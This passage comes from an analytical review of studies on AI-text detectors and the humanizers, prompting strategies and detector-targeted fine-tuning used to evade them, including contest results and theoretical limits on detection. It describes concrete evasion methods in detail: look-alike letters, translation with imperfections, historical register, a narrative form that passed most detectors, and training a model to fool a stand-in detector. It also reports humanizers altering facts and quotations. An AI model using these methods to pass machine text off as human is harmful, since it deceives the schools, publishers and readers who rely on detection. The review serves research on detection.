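Pagan and colleagues also report a trade-off between sounding human and preserving meaning. They scored how similar each AI reply was in meaning to the user's actual reply, with 1 meaning identical. On Reddit, the median score fell from 0.25 to 0.20 as improved prompts made the replies sound more human.

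The results for the 20 candidates fit the idea of a trade-off less well. Choosing the most human-sounding candidate left the median similarity on Reddit at 0.19, almost the same as without selection. Choosing the candidate closest to the user's real reply raised it to 0.36. The two criteria picked the same candidate 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. If style and meaning were in conflict, the criteria should agree less often than chance, so style and meaning look unrelated among these candidates. Low similarity is also not necessarily a failure, because the user could have answered the same post in many other ways.

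### Does humanizing backfire?

Creanga and Dinu make the stronger claim that asking a model to make text sound more human makes it easier to detect, but in their experiment the rewritten texts became slightly harder to detect. Mistral-7B rewrote machine-made texts three times, and a supervised detector scored them before and after. The average score fell from 0.9999 to 0.9491, and the share of texts that escaped detection rose from 0% to 5%. The experiment could hardly have shown the texts becoming easier to detect, because a score of 0.9999 has practically no room to rise.

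Verb diversity, the number of different verbs in a text divided by the total number of verbs, rose from 0.77 to 0.92 after rewriting, while human texts averaged 0.57. Creanga and Dinu take this to mean that the rewrites had moved further from human writing, and that the detector responds to such diversity.

The ratio depends heavily on length, however, because a longer text has more opportunities to repeat a verb. The rewrites had 18 verbs on average, the original machine texts 50 and the human texts 62. Suppose a writer picks every verb at random from the same 50. In a text with n verbs, the expected ratio is:

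$$\frac{50\,(1 - 0.98^{\,n})}{n}$$

This gives 0.58 for 62 verbs and 0.85 for 18. The same writer's vocabulary would seem much more diverse in the shorter text, and the difference equals most of the gap that Creanga and Dinu found between human texts and rewrites. A fair comparison would use excerpts with equal numbers of verbs.

Length does not fully explain differences in verb diversity. In a separate test, Mistral-7B wrote texts on 100 topics in several styles. Verb diversity was 0.95 in the expert style and 0.82 in the neutral style, although the two groups of texts were nearly the same length. The detector gave both groups an average score of 1.000, so the difference in diversity had no visible effect on detection.

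The 95% detection rate for the rewrites is also less impressive than it sounds, because at the same threshold this detector flagged about three-quarters of human-written abstracts. The experiment does show that three rounds of rewriting by this model seldom got a text past this detector. The signal also seems to be spread across the whole text. When Creanga and Dinu searched for individual word swaps that would lower the score, they found none worth making in 49 of 50 texts.

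Their most successful evasion, which let 41% of texts escape, was to swap letters for look-alikes. This corrupts the detector's input and involves no imitation. A standard character normalisation method made no difference because it does not convert letters between alphabets, but a lookup table that does so reduced the share to 2%. The table works because the original words are still recoverable, but no lookup table can restore the original wording of a paraphrased text.

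### Humanizers that get past detectors

Commercial humanizers can be much more effective. Masrour and colleagues examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and grouped them by the quality of their output. The worst added invented citations, strings of question marks or nonsensical sentences. The researchers then tested several detectors on AI-written student essays, before and after the tools with the best output had rewritten them. The table shows the share of AI essays caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

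| Detector | Original AI essays | Humanized AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% |
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% |
| Pangram Labs, without humanized training texts | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pangram Labs, with humanized training texts | 100% | 98.3% |

The researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detectors and competes with GPTZero, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. Still, their detector did well even without training on humanized texts.

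Training on known evasions looks more valuable at the detectors' default thresholds, where it raised the share of humanized essays caught from 73.1% to 97.5%. But it also raised the share of essays wrongly flagged, among those students wrote themselves, from 0.27% to 3.40%.

Masrour and colleagues also built a humanizer to fool their own detector, but the detector still caught 93.2% of the humanizer's output at the default threshold. They tuned the humanizer once, on examples from existing tools that the detector had missed. This is a weaker test than the experiments on altered images, where the evader could calculate how each change would affect the score.

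Text could pass a detector without being well written. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose the more fluent version of each text, the original or the humanized one. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the best group of tools, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. As a language model, GPT-4o may have been biased towards the style of AI text, so these figures don't measure what human readers would prefer.

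*Triospect* (Bao, Rong et al., 2026) compared commercial rewriting tools with human editors. Five annotators changed more than half of each AI text they edited, replacing words and altering and reordering sentences. The zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT still recognised these texts with high accuracy but often failed on the tools' output, so the human edits moved the detector's statistic less than the tools' edits did. However, the annotators had to follow instructions about the kinds of edit to make, and people rewriting freely might have changed the texts more.

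Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.627 across all the humanizing methods that Bao and colleagues tested. As a remedy, they use a language model to produce one version of the text that keeps its ideas in simpler wording and another that keeps its style but replaces its subject. Fast-DetectGPT scores the original and both new versions, and a statistical model combines the three scores. The researchers reason that a humanizer changes a text's wording far more than its content, so the simplified version should still carry traces of the AI's choice of content.

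The combined detector raised the AUROC on humanized text from 0.627 to 0.850. At a 1% false-positive rate, though, it caught only 44% of humanized texts, compared with 31% for Fast-DetectGPT alone.

### The same rewrite can help one detector and hurt another

In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested five detectors on passages from American federal agencies. They paired each human original with an AI version of the same content, which an openly available humanizer then rewrote. Besides familiar detectors, they used Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers, and asked it whether a human or an AI had produced the text. The table gives AUROCs against the human originals for three of the five detectors.

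| Detector | AI version | After humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 |
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 |

The humanizer made the text easier to detect for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which rely on word probabilities, but harder for Jev. The rewrite therefore can't be ranked as more or less human on a single scale.

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT started with AUROCs of only 0.37 and 0.39 on the AI versions of the passages from 2026, so they tended to rate the AI text as more human than the human text. The researchers do not know why. The AI versions were deliberately stiff rewrites of human passages, and detectors may detect text that a model writes from scratch more easily. Jev's advantage may also be specific to this material. In an earlier trial with 30 texts, which included output from commercial humanizers, the other two detectors did about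 as well as Jev. Jev also flagged 24% of the human originals as AI at a threshold of 0.5.

### What happens to the facts

Detector scores do not show whether a humanized text is still true. Wang and colleagues also checked the output of 11 commercial humanizers from a public leaderboard. Their program searched each rewrite for the numbers, names of people and organisations, and passages in quotation marks that appeared in the source text. Twenty of the source texts contained at least one such detail.

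Each tool changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of these texts, depending on the tool. The tools changed quoted passages most often, and none kept more than four of the 15 word for word. But only six of the 15 were statements by named people. The others included sample sentences and a technical term, and rewording those does not necessarily make a text false. When the researchers counted only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%, with ten of the 11 tools at 20% or more.

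The program makes errors. In the stricter of two accuracy checks, both done by AI systems rather than people, 26 of the 31 changes it reported were genuine. It also misses some changes. One humanizer turned advice to rest for two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, and the program did not flag the change because the number two appeared elsewhere in the text.

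The openly available humanizer did better on the federal passages, where it kept at least 97% of numbers and names. It still reworded at least two-thirds of the quotations, most of them statements by named people, despite instructions to leave quotations unchanged.

There is only weak evidence that the tools that evade detectors best damage the most facts, although they presumably make the most changes. Wang and colleagues compared the share of details each tool kept with the average probability that seven commercial detectors gave its output of being human. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.46, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08. The tool that evaded detection best, with an average probability of 0.96, altered details in 65% of the texts, compared with 55% for the tool that evaded it worst, at 0.13.

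## Retrained AI-text detectors at the ELOQUENT 2026 contest

When a way of humanizing AI text becomes widely known, developers can retrain their detectors on examples of it, and evaders then have to find another way. An annual contest called Voight-Kampff tests both sides. Some teams build detectors for PAN, a workshop series on text forensics. Others compete at ELOQUENT, a lab that evaluates language models, by trying to produce machine text that the detectors accept as human.

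In the first contest, in 2024, detectors had to pick the human text from each pair, and they won easily. Since 2025 they have had to judge single texts. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, planned the 2026 edition around new ways to build and defeat detectors.

### The 2025 contest

For 2025, the organisers chose 22 human texts, including extracts from old novels, a piece of fan fiction, a Nobel Peace Prize speech and part of the Maastricht Treaty. ChatGPT summarised each one, and the evading teams had language models write texts of about 500 words from the summaries. The detectors scored every text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), with exactly 0.5 meaning undecided.

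*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, the organisers' report by Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, gives the results. An entry's score was 1 − C@1, averaged over all the detectors. C@1 is a form of accuracy that gives a detector partial credit for an undecided verdict. Because the entries contained only machine text, their scores were almost the same as their average fool rates.

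| Kind of entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Translation with imperfections | 0.626 |
| Translation alone | 0.618 |
| Text from GPT-2 | 0.477 |
| Look-alike letters | 0.436 |
| Imitation of an invented person | 0.083 |

Text from GPT-2, an old and weak model absent from PAN's training data, got past the detectors far more often than a newer model's imitation of a person. One of the organisers' own disguises was to ask models to write like a young child. These texts got past most detectors, and did even better against the ten best than against the whole field. The organisers suspect that the best detectors had adapted too closely to typical AI writing.

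The detectors also wrongly flagged human texts 15% of the time on average. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute all of these errors to two texts, the treaty and an introduction to language models. But if every detector had flagged both, and no other human text, the average would be only 9% (2 of 22). Some detectors must therefore have flagged other human texts too.

The winning detector did much better than the rest. It missed 1.8% of machine texts across PAN's whole test collection and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. Its developers replaced letters in part of the training data with look-alikes and picked the version that performed best on texts from outside the contest.

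### Four language models and three retrained detectors

For the 2026 contest, Galat and Rizoiu asked which evasions would still work against detectors trained on the 2025 methods. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the openly available Qwen3.6 each wrote on 66 topics from the three contests in five ways: plainly, with imperfections, with translation, with both, and with another kind of translation. This gave 1,320 texts. The researchers tested newer kinds of evasion on the 20 topics from 2026, which they describe as held out, and report those results for Claude only.

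They began with five ordinary detectors. One counts short sequences of words, and imperfections fooled it most. Translation affected the other four more: Binoculars, two simpler detectors based on word probabilities, and a supervised RoBERTa detector. The winning recipe of 2025 combined translation with imperfections and raised the fool rate of all five detectors for all four language models.

The RoBERTa detector was affected most, although it had an AUROC of 0.9994 on texts like those in its training data. Galat and Rizoiu think that it had learned what fluent English looks like in that data, and that it classified translated text as human because the text didn't fit this pattern. If so, a detector that is more accurate on familiar text could also be more confident in its errors on other text.

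The researchers then retrained three detectors, all based on a larger version of RoBERTa. The training data combined their own machine-generated texts with human texts from PAN's 2025 collection.

| Retrained detector | Difference in training |
|---|---|
| Genre-split | Each version trains without one genre and judges only texts of that genre |
| Evasion-split | Each version trains without one of the five kinds of machine text |
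| Book-augmented | Like evasion-split, but with about 1,000 passages from old books among the human texts |

Leaving something out of training matters because a detector could otherwise just memorise the texts it has to judge.

### What survived retraining

Galat and Rizoiu tried two opposite strategies. In one, they had Claude write in a historical register, with the vocabulary and phrasing of an earlier period, because they expected a detector to have been trained on little machine text like that. In the other, they had Claude imitate human texts from PAN's training data, which the detectors had been trained on as examples of human writing. The table shows the fool rates.

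| Kind of Claude text | Ordinary RoBERTa detector | Genre-split detector | Evasion-split detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation with imperfections | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Historical register, basic version | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.640 |
| Historical register, strongest version | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.798 |
| Imitation of human training texts | 0.702 | not reported | 0.006 |

(For imitation, the paper attributes the 0.702 only to "the baseline", which is presumably the same RoBERTa detector.)

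Retraining made the 2025 recipe almost entirely ineffective. Over all 66 topics, its fool rate against the genre-split detector was between 0.012 and 0.025, depending on the language model. The evasion-split detector's result is more informative, because the version that classified these texts had not been trained on the recipe. It had been trained on translation and imperfections separately, which was apparently enough for it to recognise the combination.

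Historical register, by contrast, became more effective. Galat and Rizoiu report an up to 50-fold improvement over the 2025 recipe, which is the ratio of 0.798 to 0.015. The ratio is 14 against the genre-split detector.

Before generating the texts, the researchers predicted that imitation would have a fool rate of at least 0.85 against the book-augmented detector, but the actual rate was 0.000. They also predicted that imitating well-known authors would work, but of the first three authors they tried, only imitations of one, whose prose resembles older writing, had a high fool rate, 0.749.

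Historical register also made the texts seem only slightly less human. The raters were all language models, and none rated text from its own model family. On average, they put the likelihood that a text was human-written at 0.54 for plain Claude text, 0.50 and 0.535 for the two versions of historical register, and 0.30 for the 2025 recipe.

### Problems with the fool rates

These fool rates are probably averages of the detectors' scores. The paper gives 0.012 for GPT-5.4, which can't be the share of texts that passed, because with one text on each of 66 topics the lowest possible share above zero is 1/66, or about 0.015. An average score is close to that share if a detector scores almost everything near 0 or 1, but the two could be quite different if many scores fall in between.

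A more serious problem is that the genre-split detector missed more than half of the undisguised AI text from each of four models. According to the paper, its fool rate for Claude was 0.71 lower with the 2025 recipe than with plain text. Since the recipe's rate was 0.025, the rate for plain text must have been about 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.53 for GPT-5.4, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.51 for Qwen. Such a detector would be of little use to a publisher or a school, however well it caught the 2025 recipe.

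Four of the five kinds of machine text in the training data involved translation or imperfections, so the detector may have learned to recognise these instead of AI writing in general. But some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Galat and Rizoiu write that the ordinary RoBERTa detector scored plain Claude text at about 1.00 and text from the 2025 recipe at about 0.001, which should change the fool rate by nearly 1, but they report a change of 0.71. The implied rates for plain text, which the paper does not list directly, could therefore also be wrong.

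Galat and Rizoiu report that the genre-split detector wrongly flagged at most 4% of human texts from PAN's collection. They give no false-positive rate for the other two retrained detectors.

### Adding old books to the training data

Adding old prose to a detector's training data did not help it catch AI text written in a historical register. Galat and Rizoiu added the 1,000 passages from old books to the human texts to test whether this register passed because the detector had been trained on too little old prose. They predicted that the strongest version's fool rate would fall from 0.798 to 0.20 or less, but it rose to 0.846. The basic version's rate rose from 0.640 to 0.657. The 2025 recipe's rate fell from 0.015 to 0.000, so the detector had not simply become more likely to label any text as human.

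As a remedy, the researchers added old prose by humans but none by machines, which can backfire. For example, a hypothetical detector's training data might contain 50 texts in an old style, 40 of them written by humans.

| Training data | Old-style human texts | Old-style machine texts | Share by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| With 1,000 human passages | 1,040 | 10 | 99% |
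| With 1,000 human and 1,000 machine passages | 1,040 | 1,010 | 51% |

A detector retrained on only the human passages learns to treat an old style as almost certain proof of a human author. Including the machine passages too removes that cue, so the detector has to rely on some other difference between human and machine prose.

Galat and Rizoiu similarly think the old books widened the range of text that the detector accepts without teaching it to tell genuine old prose from an imitation. They did not test the two-sided remedy. In malware detection, too, new labelled examples did little against disguises until the defender added disguised files.

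Training on the old books may still have helped the detector wrongly flag fewer genuine historical texts, which the study did not measure. That would matter to a library or an archive, even if the detector also missed more machine imitations.

### Detectors that had never seen the study's texts

A developer who trains only on PAN's public data would not have the texts that Galat and Rizoiu used for retraining. To represent such a developer, the researchers trained three more supervised detectors on PAN's 2025 data alone. They then generated 6,500 new Claude texts of 11 kinds. The table compares the average fool rate of these three detectors with that of the book-augmented detector.

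| Kind of Claude text | PAN-trained detectors | Book-augmented detector |
|---|---|---|
| Historical register, basic version | 0.05 | 0.657 |
| Historical register, strongest version | 0.19 | 0.846 |
| Drastically simplified language | 0.93 | 0.000 |
| Loosely structured prose | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The order is almost exactly reversed. The PAN-trained detectors caught most of the historical texts that the retrained detector accepted as human, while the retrained detector caught the simplified and loosely structured texts that the others missed. None of the 11 kinds of text did well against both.

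PAN's training data is a likely reason. According to Bevendorff and colleagues, 7,300 of its 9,101 human texts were passages of nineteenth-century fiction. The machine texts included 7,397 imitations of the same kind of fiction, which the organisers generated by asking language models to continue the novels in their authors' style. Humans therefore wrote about half of the old-style texts, as in the last row of the imaginary example, so a detector could not use old-fashioned prose alone to distinguish human from machine writing. The organisers found that machine-written fiction was among the easiest material for the 2025 detectors to catch.

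The choice of model also seems to matter, in addition to the training data. The ordinary RoBERTa detector in the first test had also trained on PAN's 2025 data, and its fool rate for the strongest historical version was 0.57. In the second test, a larger version of RoBERTa with the same source of training data had a rate of 0.18. The second test used newly generated texts, which might account for part of this large gap.

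### A narrative form that passed both

Galat and Rizoiu noticed that some loosely structured texts got past the book-augmented detector, mostly on topics that suited a story. They then generated 300 texts by having Claude use a particular narrative form for every topic, whether or not the topic called for one.

| Detector | Fool rate |
|---|---|
| Three PAN-trained detectors | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Two detectors based on GPT-2's word probabilities | 0.97 and 1.00 |
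| Book-augmented detector | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 1.00 |

The form worked badly for argument. On one topic, an essay in music criticism, the book-augmented detector scored all 14 texts at 1.0. Galat and Rizoiu think the structure of the argument still showed through the story.

The 0.65 may be too high for new material. The researchers chose this form after studying which texts had passed the book-augmented detector, then tested it on the same detector and the same 20 topics. A fairer test would use topics and detectors that had not influenced the choice. The contest provided something close to such a test for the detectors, but not for the topics.

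### Moving into or out of the training data

Galat and Rizoiu explain their results by where an evasion moves a text relative to the detector's training data. Imitating the detector's human training texts moves a machine text into a region where the detector has many training examples and is accurate, so they think retraining stops this kind of evasion. They think retraining doesn't stop evasions that use a historical register or an unusual narrative form, because these move the text out of distribution, where the detector has few relevant examples.

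The idea is plausible because a supervised detector must place every text on one side of its threshold, even a text unlike any in its training data. But this alone does not predict which side that will be. Drastically simplified language is also far from normal writing, and the retrained detectors caught all of it. Galat and Rizoiu accept this and limit their claim to particular kinds of unfamiliar text, mainly historical register and the narrative form. The narrowed theory describes which evasions passed but does little to predict which will pass next.

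The evidence that imitation fails is also weaker than it looks. Galat and Rizoiu write that imitation worked "only weakly" against the baseline detector, but its fool rate there was 0.702, higher than the 0.57 for the strongest historical version. Imitation failed only against the retrained detectors, so the failure may be due more to what those detectors had learned than to imitation itself.

The detectors could have learned to recognise Claude's writing, since Claude produced a quarter of the machine texts in the study's 2025-style collection and also wrote the imitations. If so, an imitation by an unfamiliar model might have passed, but the study did not test one. Recognising Claude can't be the whole explanation, because Claude also wrote the successful historical texts.

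Galat and Rizoiu argue that another reason for the failure is that imitation changes vocabulary and grammar but leaves the underlying word probabilities typical of a machine. This fits the general difference between surface features and detector statistics, but it is a guess here because they report no perplexity or other measure of word probability for the imitations, nor a result from Binoculars, which would have tested the claim directly.

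The historical texts might have stayed within the range of the training data. The retrained detectors learned from what the paper calls "matched" human texts from PAN's collection, but the paper doesn't specify their genres. If the researchers drew them in PAN's usual proportions, about 80% were nineteenth-century fiction, while the machine texts had no comparable old-style group. Old prose would then have been a sign of a human author for these detectors, and a historical register would have made Claude's texts more like the human examples, which would be successful imitation.

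That alternative would explain why adding old books raised the fool rate and why detectors that had seen machine-written old fiction were harder to fool. But if most of PAN's human texts were old fiction, a random handful would almost always include some, so Claude's imitations should also have sounded old-fashioned and sometimes passed. Perhaps the researchers imitated passages from other genres, or perhaps Claude's attempt to copy several authors at once made its text detectable. A list of the genres on both sides would resolve much of this uncertainty.

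Both explanations imply that how a detector classifies text in a given style depends on who wrote the examples of that style in its training data. They differ on whether the historical texts that evaded detection were unfamiliar or resembled familiar human ones. A defender could address unfamiliar text with broader training data or a separate alarm, and a misleading style with machine-written examples of that style.

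### The 2026 leaderboard

The contest tested the evasions against detectors built by other teams. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* describes the training data as essays, news and fiction, with machine texts from models told to mimic particular human writers. The table shows some of the top ten entries.

| Entry | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| uts-claude-v11 | 1 | 0.144 |
| uts-claude-v4 | 2 | 0.164 |
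| roundtrip_imper | 3 | 0.197 |
| uts-qwen-v7 | 5 | 0.308 |
| Dargk | 6 | 0.320 |
| Dargk, "LoRA beta0" | 7 | 0.338 |
| source_anchored_synth | 9 | 0.499 |
| Anlam-Turing, "direct" | 10 | 0.926 |

Lower scores were better for evaders in 2026, whereas higher scores were better in 2025, so the 2026 scores are not fool rates. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes them as a measure of how closely an entry resembles "source-like behavior" but gives no formula. For the team's better entry, it lists 337 lower, 432 equal and 1,811 higher comparisons.

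That makes 2,580 comparisons, or 129 for each of the 20 topics. Each one most likely compares a detector's score for the machine text with its score for the human original. If so, the detectors rated this entry as more machine-like than the original in 70% of comparisons, equally machine-like in 17% and less machine-like in 13%. The overall score of 0.320 might then be the average difference, but this is an inference from the numbers.

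The third-placed entry has almost the same name as Galat and Rizoiu's label for the 2025 recipe, which had nearly stopped working against their retrained detectors. They count the entry among their own, but none of the five submissions they describe is based on the recipe, so it is unclear what the entry contained. If it did use the recipe, it still outranked most other entries, and the developers of the contest's detectors had apparently not retrained them enough to stop it.

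The ninth-placed entry's name matches the strongest version of historical register, the most successful evasion against the retrained detectors. Its poor result fits the earlier reversal. Detectors trained on PAN's fiction, with human and machine examples side by side, would be hard to fool with old-fashioned prose. The best evasion therefore depended on the training data of the contest's hidden detectors.

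Galat and Rizoiu see the leaderboard as confirmation of their theory because the winning entry relied heavily on the narrative form. The result does support the form, which also evaded the PAN-trained detectors in Galat and Rizoiu's own tests. But they used eight detectors to help choose the entry's texts, so its success also reflects that selection.

Tommasel and Rodriguez trained a small Llama model to evade a stand-in detector, which they had built from PAN's 2025 data in the hope that the contest's detectors would work similarly. When the model wrote one text per topic, 59.1% passed the stand-in. Generating several texts per topic and keeping the one that the stand-in rated most human raised the pass rate to 98.5%, or 65 of 66. With the untrained model, only one of 66 passed, even with several attempts.

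Despite this nearly perfect result, the entry came only sixth in the contest. A second version, which had passed the stand-in detector 80.3% of the time, finished just behind the first, so most of the first version's lead disappeared against other detectors. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model had probably learned to exploit the stand-in's particular weaknesses.

The model had learned to evade the stand-in detector by writing more simply. After training, its texts averaged 374 words, down from 551, and used a less varied vocabulary. The measure of repeated word pairs rose from 0.14 to 0.22, although shorter texts normally repeat themselves less. The researchers had rewarded the model only for lowering the detector's score, not for writing more like a person.

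## Imitating one author, and judging many documents together

Training a language model only to lower a detector's score can make its text score lower than human writing, because the training rewards every further reduction. This happened when Rivera Soto and colleagues tuned three openly available models against Fast-DetectGPT. After the tuning, the detector's AUROC was 0.35, meaning that it rated the models' Reddit comments as more human than real people's comments in 65% of pairs.

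### Overshooting the human average

Fast-DetectGPT still separated the two groups, but in the wrong direction. A defender who reversed its verdicts would get an AUROC of 0.65, the same as before the tuning. But the defender seldom knows whether a suspect text comes from a model tuned to evade detection. A two-sided test covers both possibilities by flagging scores that are unusually high or unusually low for human writing.

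Such a test would catch few machine-written texts when judging them one at a time. If the scores of human and machine texts follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.65 means that their averages are 0.54 standard deviations apart. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a one-sided test would then catch 14% of text from the original models and 1% from the tuned ones. A two-sided test would catch 8% of the text from either group.

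*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger overshoot. After a second model paraphrased machine-written news articles, the AUROC of zero-shot detection fell from 0.965 to 0.252, so reversing the detector's scores would have given 0.748.

But a result below chance doesn't prove that anyone tried to evade the detector. Binoculars also did worse than chance on AI versions of recent federal passages that no humanizer had altered. A more careful evader could also aim for the human average instead of overshooting it, and the defender would then have to look for a difference in spread or another cue.

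### Why the style stayed recognisable

The tuning hardly affected the style-embedding detector, whose AUROC was still 0.96 afterwards. That detector relied on examples of the models' earlier writing, so its success means that the models still wrote much as they had before.

A defender usually has no examples from the model that wrote the text, but examples from another model may work nearly as well. In a later test with three newer models, Rivera Soto and colleagues used a stricter measure that counts only performance at false-positive rates of up to 1%. The style detector scored 0.81 to 0.92 with examples from the model under test, and 0.75 to 0.91 with examples from one of the other two. However, all three were fairly small open models, and two came from the same developer.

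The researchers also tuned the models directly against the style detector, and its AUROC again fell only to 0.96. They argue that people write in many different ways, so learning to sound less like a machine does not give a model any real person's style. The tuning may also have been too weak. It taught each model to prefer whichever of its own comments the detector rated as more human, and if those comments all had much the same style, there was little to learn. The evaders in the image experiments had a much more precise method.

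Other evasions rewrite a finished text. The table gives AUROCs for comments by another set of models.

| Rewriting | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini imitating a given author | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Style transfer by TinyStyler | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

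DIPPER is a paraphrasing model built to evade detectors, and TinyStyler is a small model that rewrites text in the style of given examples. They were the only tools here that noticeably disguised the style, but both made the text easier to detect from its word probabilities. TinyStyler also changed the meaning most. Its output had an average similarity to the original of 0.78, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases.

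The two cues failed on different texts, so a defender who used both kinds of detector would have had a good chance of catching every rewriting in the table. But a system that the researchers aimed at both cues evaded all nine detectors in their main test when the detectors judged one document at a time.

### The limit for a single document

A better detector might still catch a text that passes every existing one. How much detectors could improve depends on how far machine writing differs from human writing, a difference theorists measure with the total variation distance (TV). The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

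For example, suppose the comments on a forum differ only in length. People's comments are 50% short, 30% medium and 20% long, while a model's are 30% short, 30% medium and 40% long. The largest difference is 0.2, which occurs for both short and long comments. The best possible detector classifies long comments as machine-made and short ones as human, and guesses on medium ones.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that if human and machine texts are equally common, the best detector's error rate is ½(1 − TV). On the imaginary forum, this is 40%. No algorithm could reduce it, because most comments are of a kind that both humans and machines often write.

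Sadasivan and colleagues turned the distance into a limit on AUROC. At any threshold, the share of machine texts that a detector catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Adding up this limit over all false-positive rates gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

No detector can have an AUROC above 0.68 when the TV is 0.2, or above 0.875 when it is 0.5. Accusing somebody requires a higher TV, which must be at least 0.89 for a detector to catch 90% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

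The formula also gives the minimum TV for a given AUROC. The style detector's AUROC of 0.96 on the tuned models requires a TV of at least 0.72, so the models' comments still differed greatly from human ones, even though Fast-DetectGPT had become worse than guessing at detecting them.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect the distance to shrink as language models improve, which would make reliable detection increasingly hard. They support this with tests on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Real texts are too varied to measure the distance directly, so the researchers sorted all words and word pieces into five groups and compared only the order in which the groups appeared. By this measure, larger models were closer to human text. But merging thousands of words into five groups can only hide differences, so the true distances could be much larger and may not follow the same trend.

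### How evidence accumulates

The limit applies to a single observation, but a defender may have several. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of a social-media account that might be a bot. One post may provide almost no evidence, but an account can have hundreds of posts. If all the posts come from one source and are independent of one another, the TV between collections of human and machine posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The researchers conclude that detection is always possible with enough samples, unless human and machine writing are exactly alike.

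Suppose a detector's scores for human and machine documents follow normal distributions whose averages are only 0.3 standard deviations apart. The defender pools the documents by averaging their scores. Averaging n independent scores divides the standard deviation by √n but leaves the distance between the averages unchanged, so the AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.3\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

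where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Documents in the pool | TV between pools | Limit on AUROC | Actual AUROC | Machine pools caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 42% |

Judging 50 documents together turns a nearly useless detector into a good one, as measured by AUROC. But at a false-positive rate that a school might accept, it still misses more than half of the pools of machine-written documents.

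The best possible detector reaches the limit on AUROC only for some pairs of sources, although Chakraborty and colleagues write that it always does. In this example, averaging the scores is the best possible method, and it doesn't reach the limit.

The number of documents needed grows roughly as 1/TV². If the averages in the example were 0.15 standard deviations apart instead of 0.3, the defender would need 200 documents for an AUROC of 0.93. Closer imitation of human writing therefore means the defender needs more documents, but detection is still possible with enough of them.

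Schnell notes that the two theoretical results don't contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when an evader makes the human and machine sources more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much evidence a defender needs to tell them apart by the remaining difference. However, the theory assumes the best possible detector, which knows exactly how likely each source is to produce each text. If a real detector gives human and machine texts the same average score, averaging more of its scores won't help distinguish them.

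### What pooling exposed

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested pooling on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog posts, all between 32 and 128 tokens long. Of the nine detectors, four were zero-shot, two were supervised and three used style embeddings. Each detector scored a pool by averaging its scores for the documents in that pool.

With five documents, the style detector easily recognised the models tuned only against Fast-DetectGPT, but Fast-DetectGPT and other detectors based on word probabilities still did poorly. A two-sided test might have helped. If the tuned models overshot by 0.54 standard deviations, as in the earlier calculation, it would catch 97% of pools of 50 documents and 8% of single documents, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

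The system aimed at both cues remained hard to detect in larger pools, up to 50 comments on Reddit. On blogs, however, five posts were enough to expose it. The researchers had trained it only on Reddit, and they attribute the difference to the more formal style of blogs. Here the distribution shift harmed the system trying to evade detection, although such shifts usually harm the detector. The system still did well on Amazon reviews, which were also absent from its training data, so a change of domain does not always have this effect.

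The blog posts averaged about 104 tokens and the Reddit comments 58, but this difference explains little of the gap. In the repetition with newer models, the best detector scored 0.87 on five blog posts and only 0.68 on ten Reddit comments, which contain slightly more text in total. (These scores again count only false-positive rates up to 1%.) With 25 blog posts, the best detector made no errors.

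Each of these results comes from whichever of the nine detectors did best at that pool size. The researchers used the best detector to avoid overstating how well the evasion works, but a real defender has to pick one without knowing which will succeed. An average defender would therefore need more documents.

The researchers also applied the system to 250 essays, pooling paragraphs instead of whole documents. When the system was used in one way, its output could be detected without error from three paragraphs, but when it was used in another, the best detector still scored only 0.74 with five. The number of documents a defender needs therefore depends on the evader's method as well as on the domain.

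### When the documents come from one person

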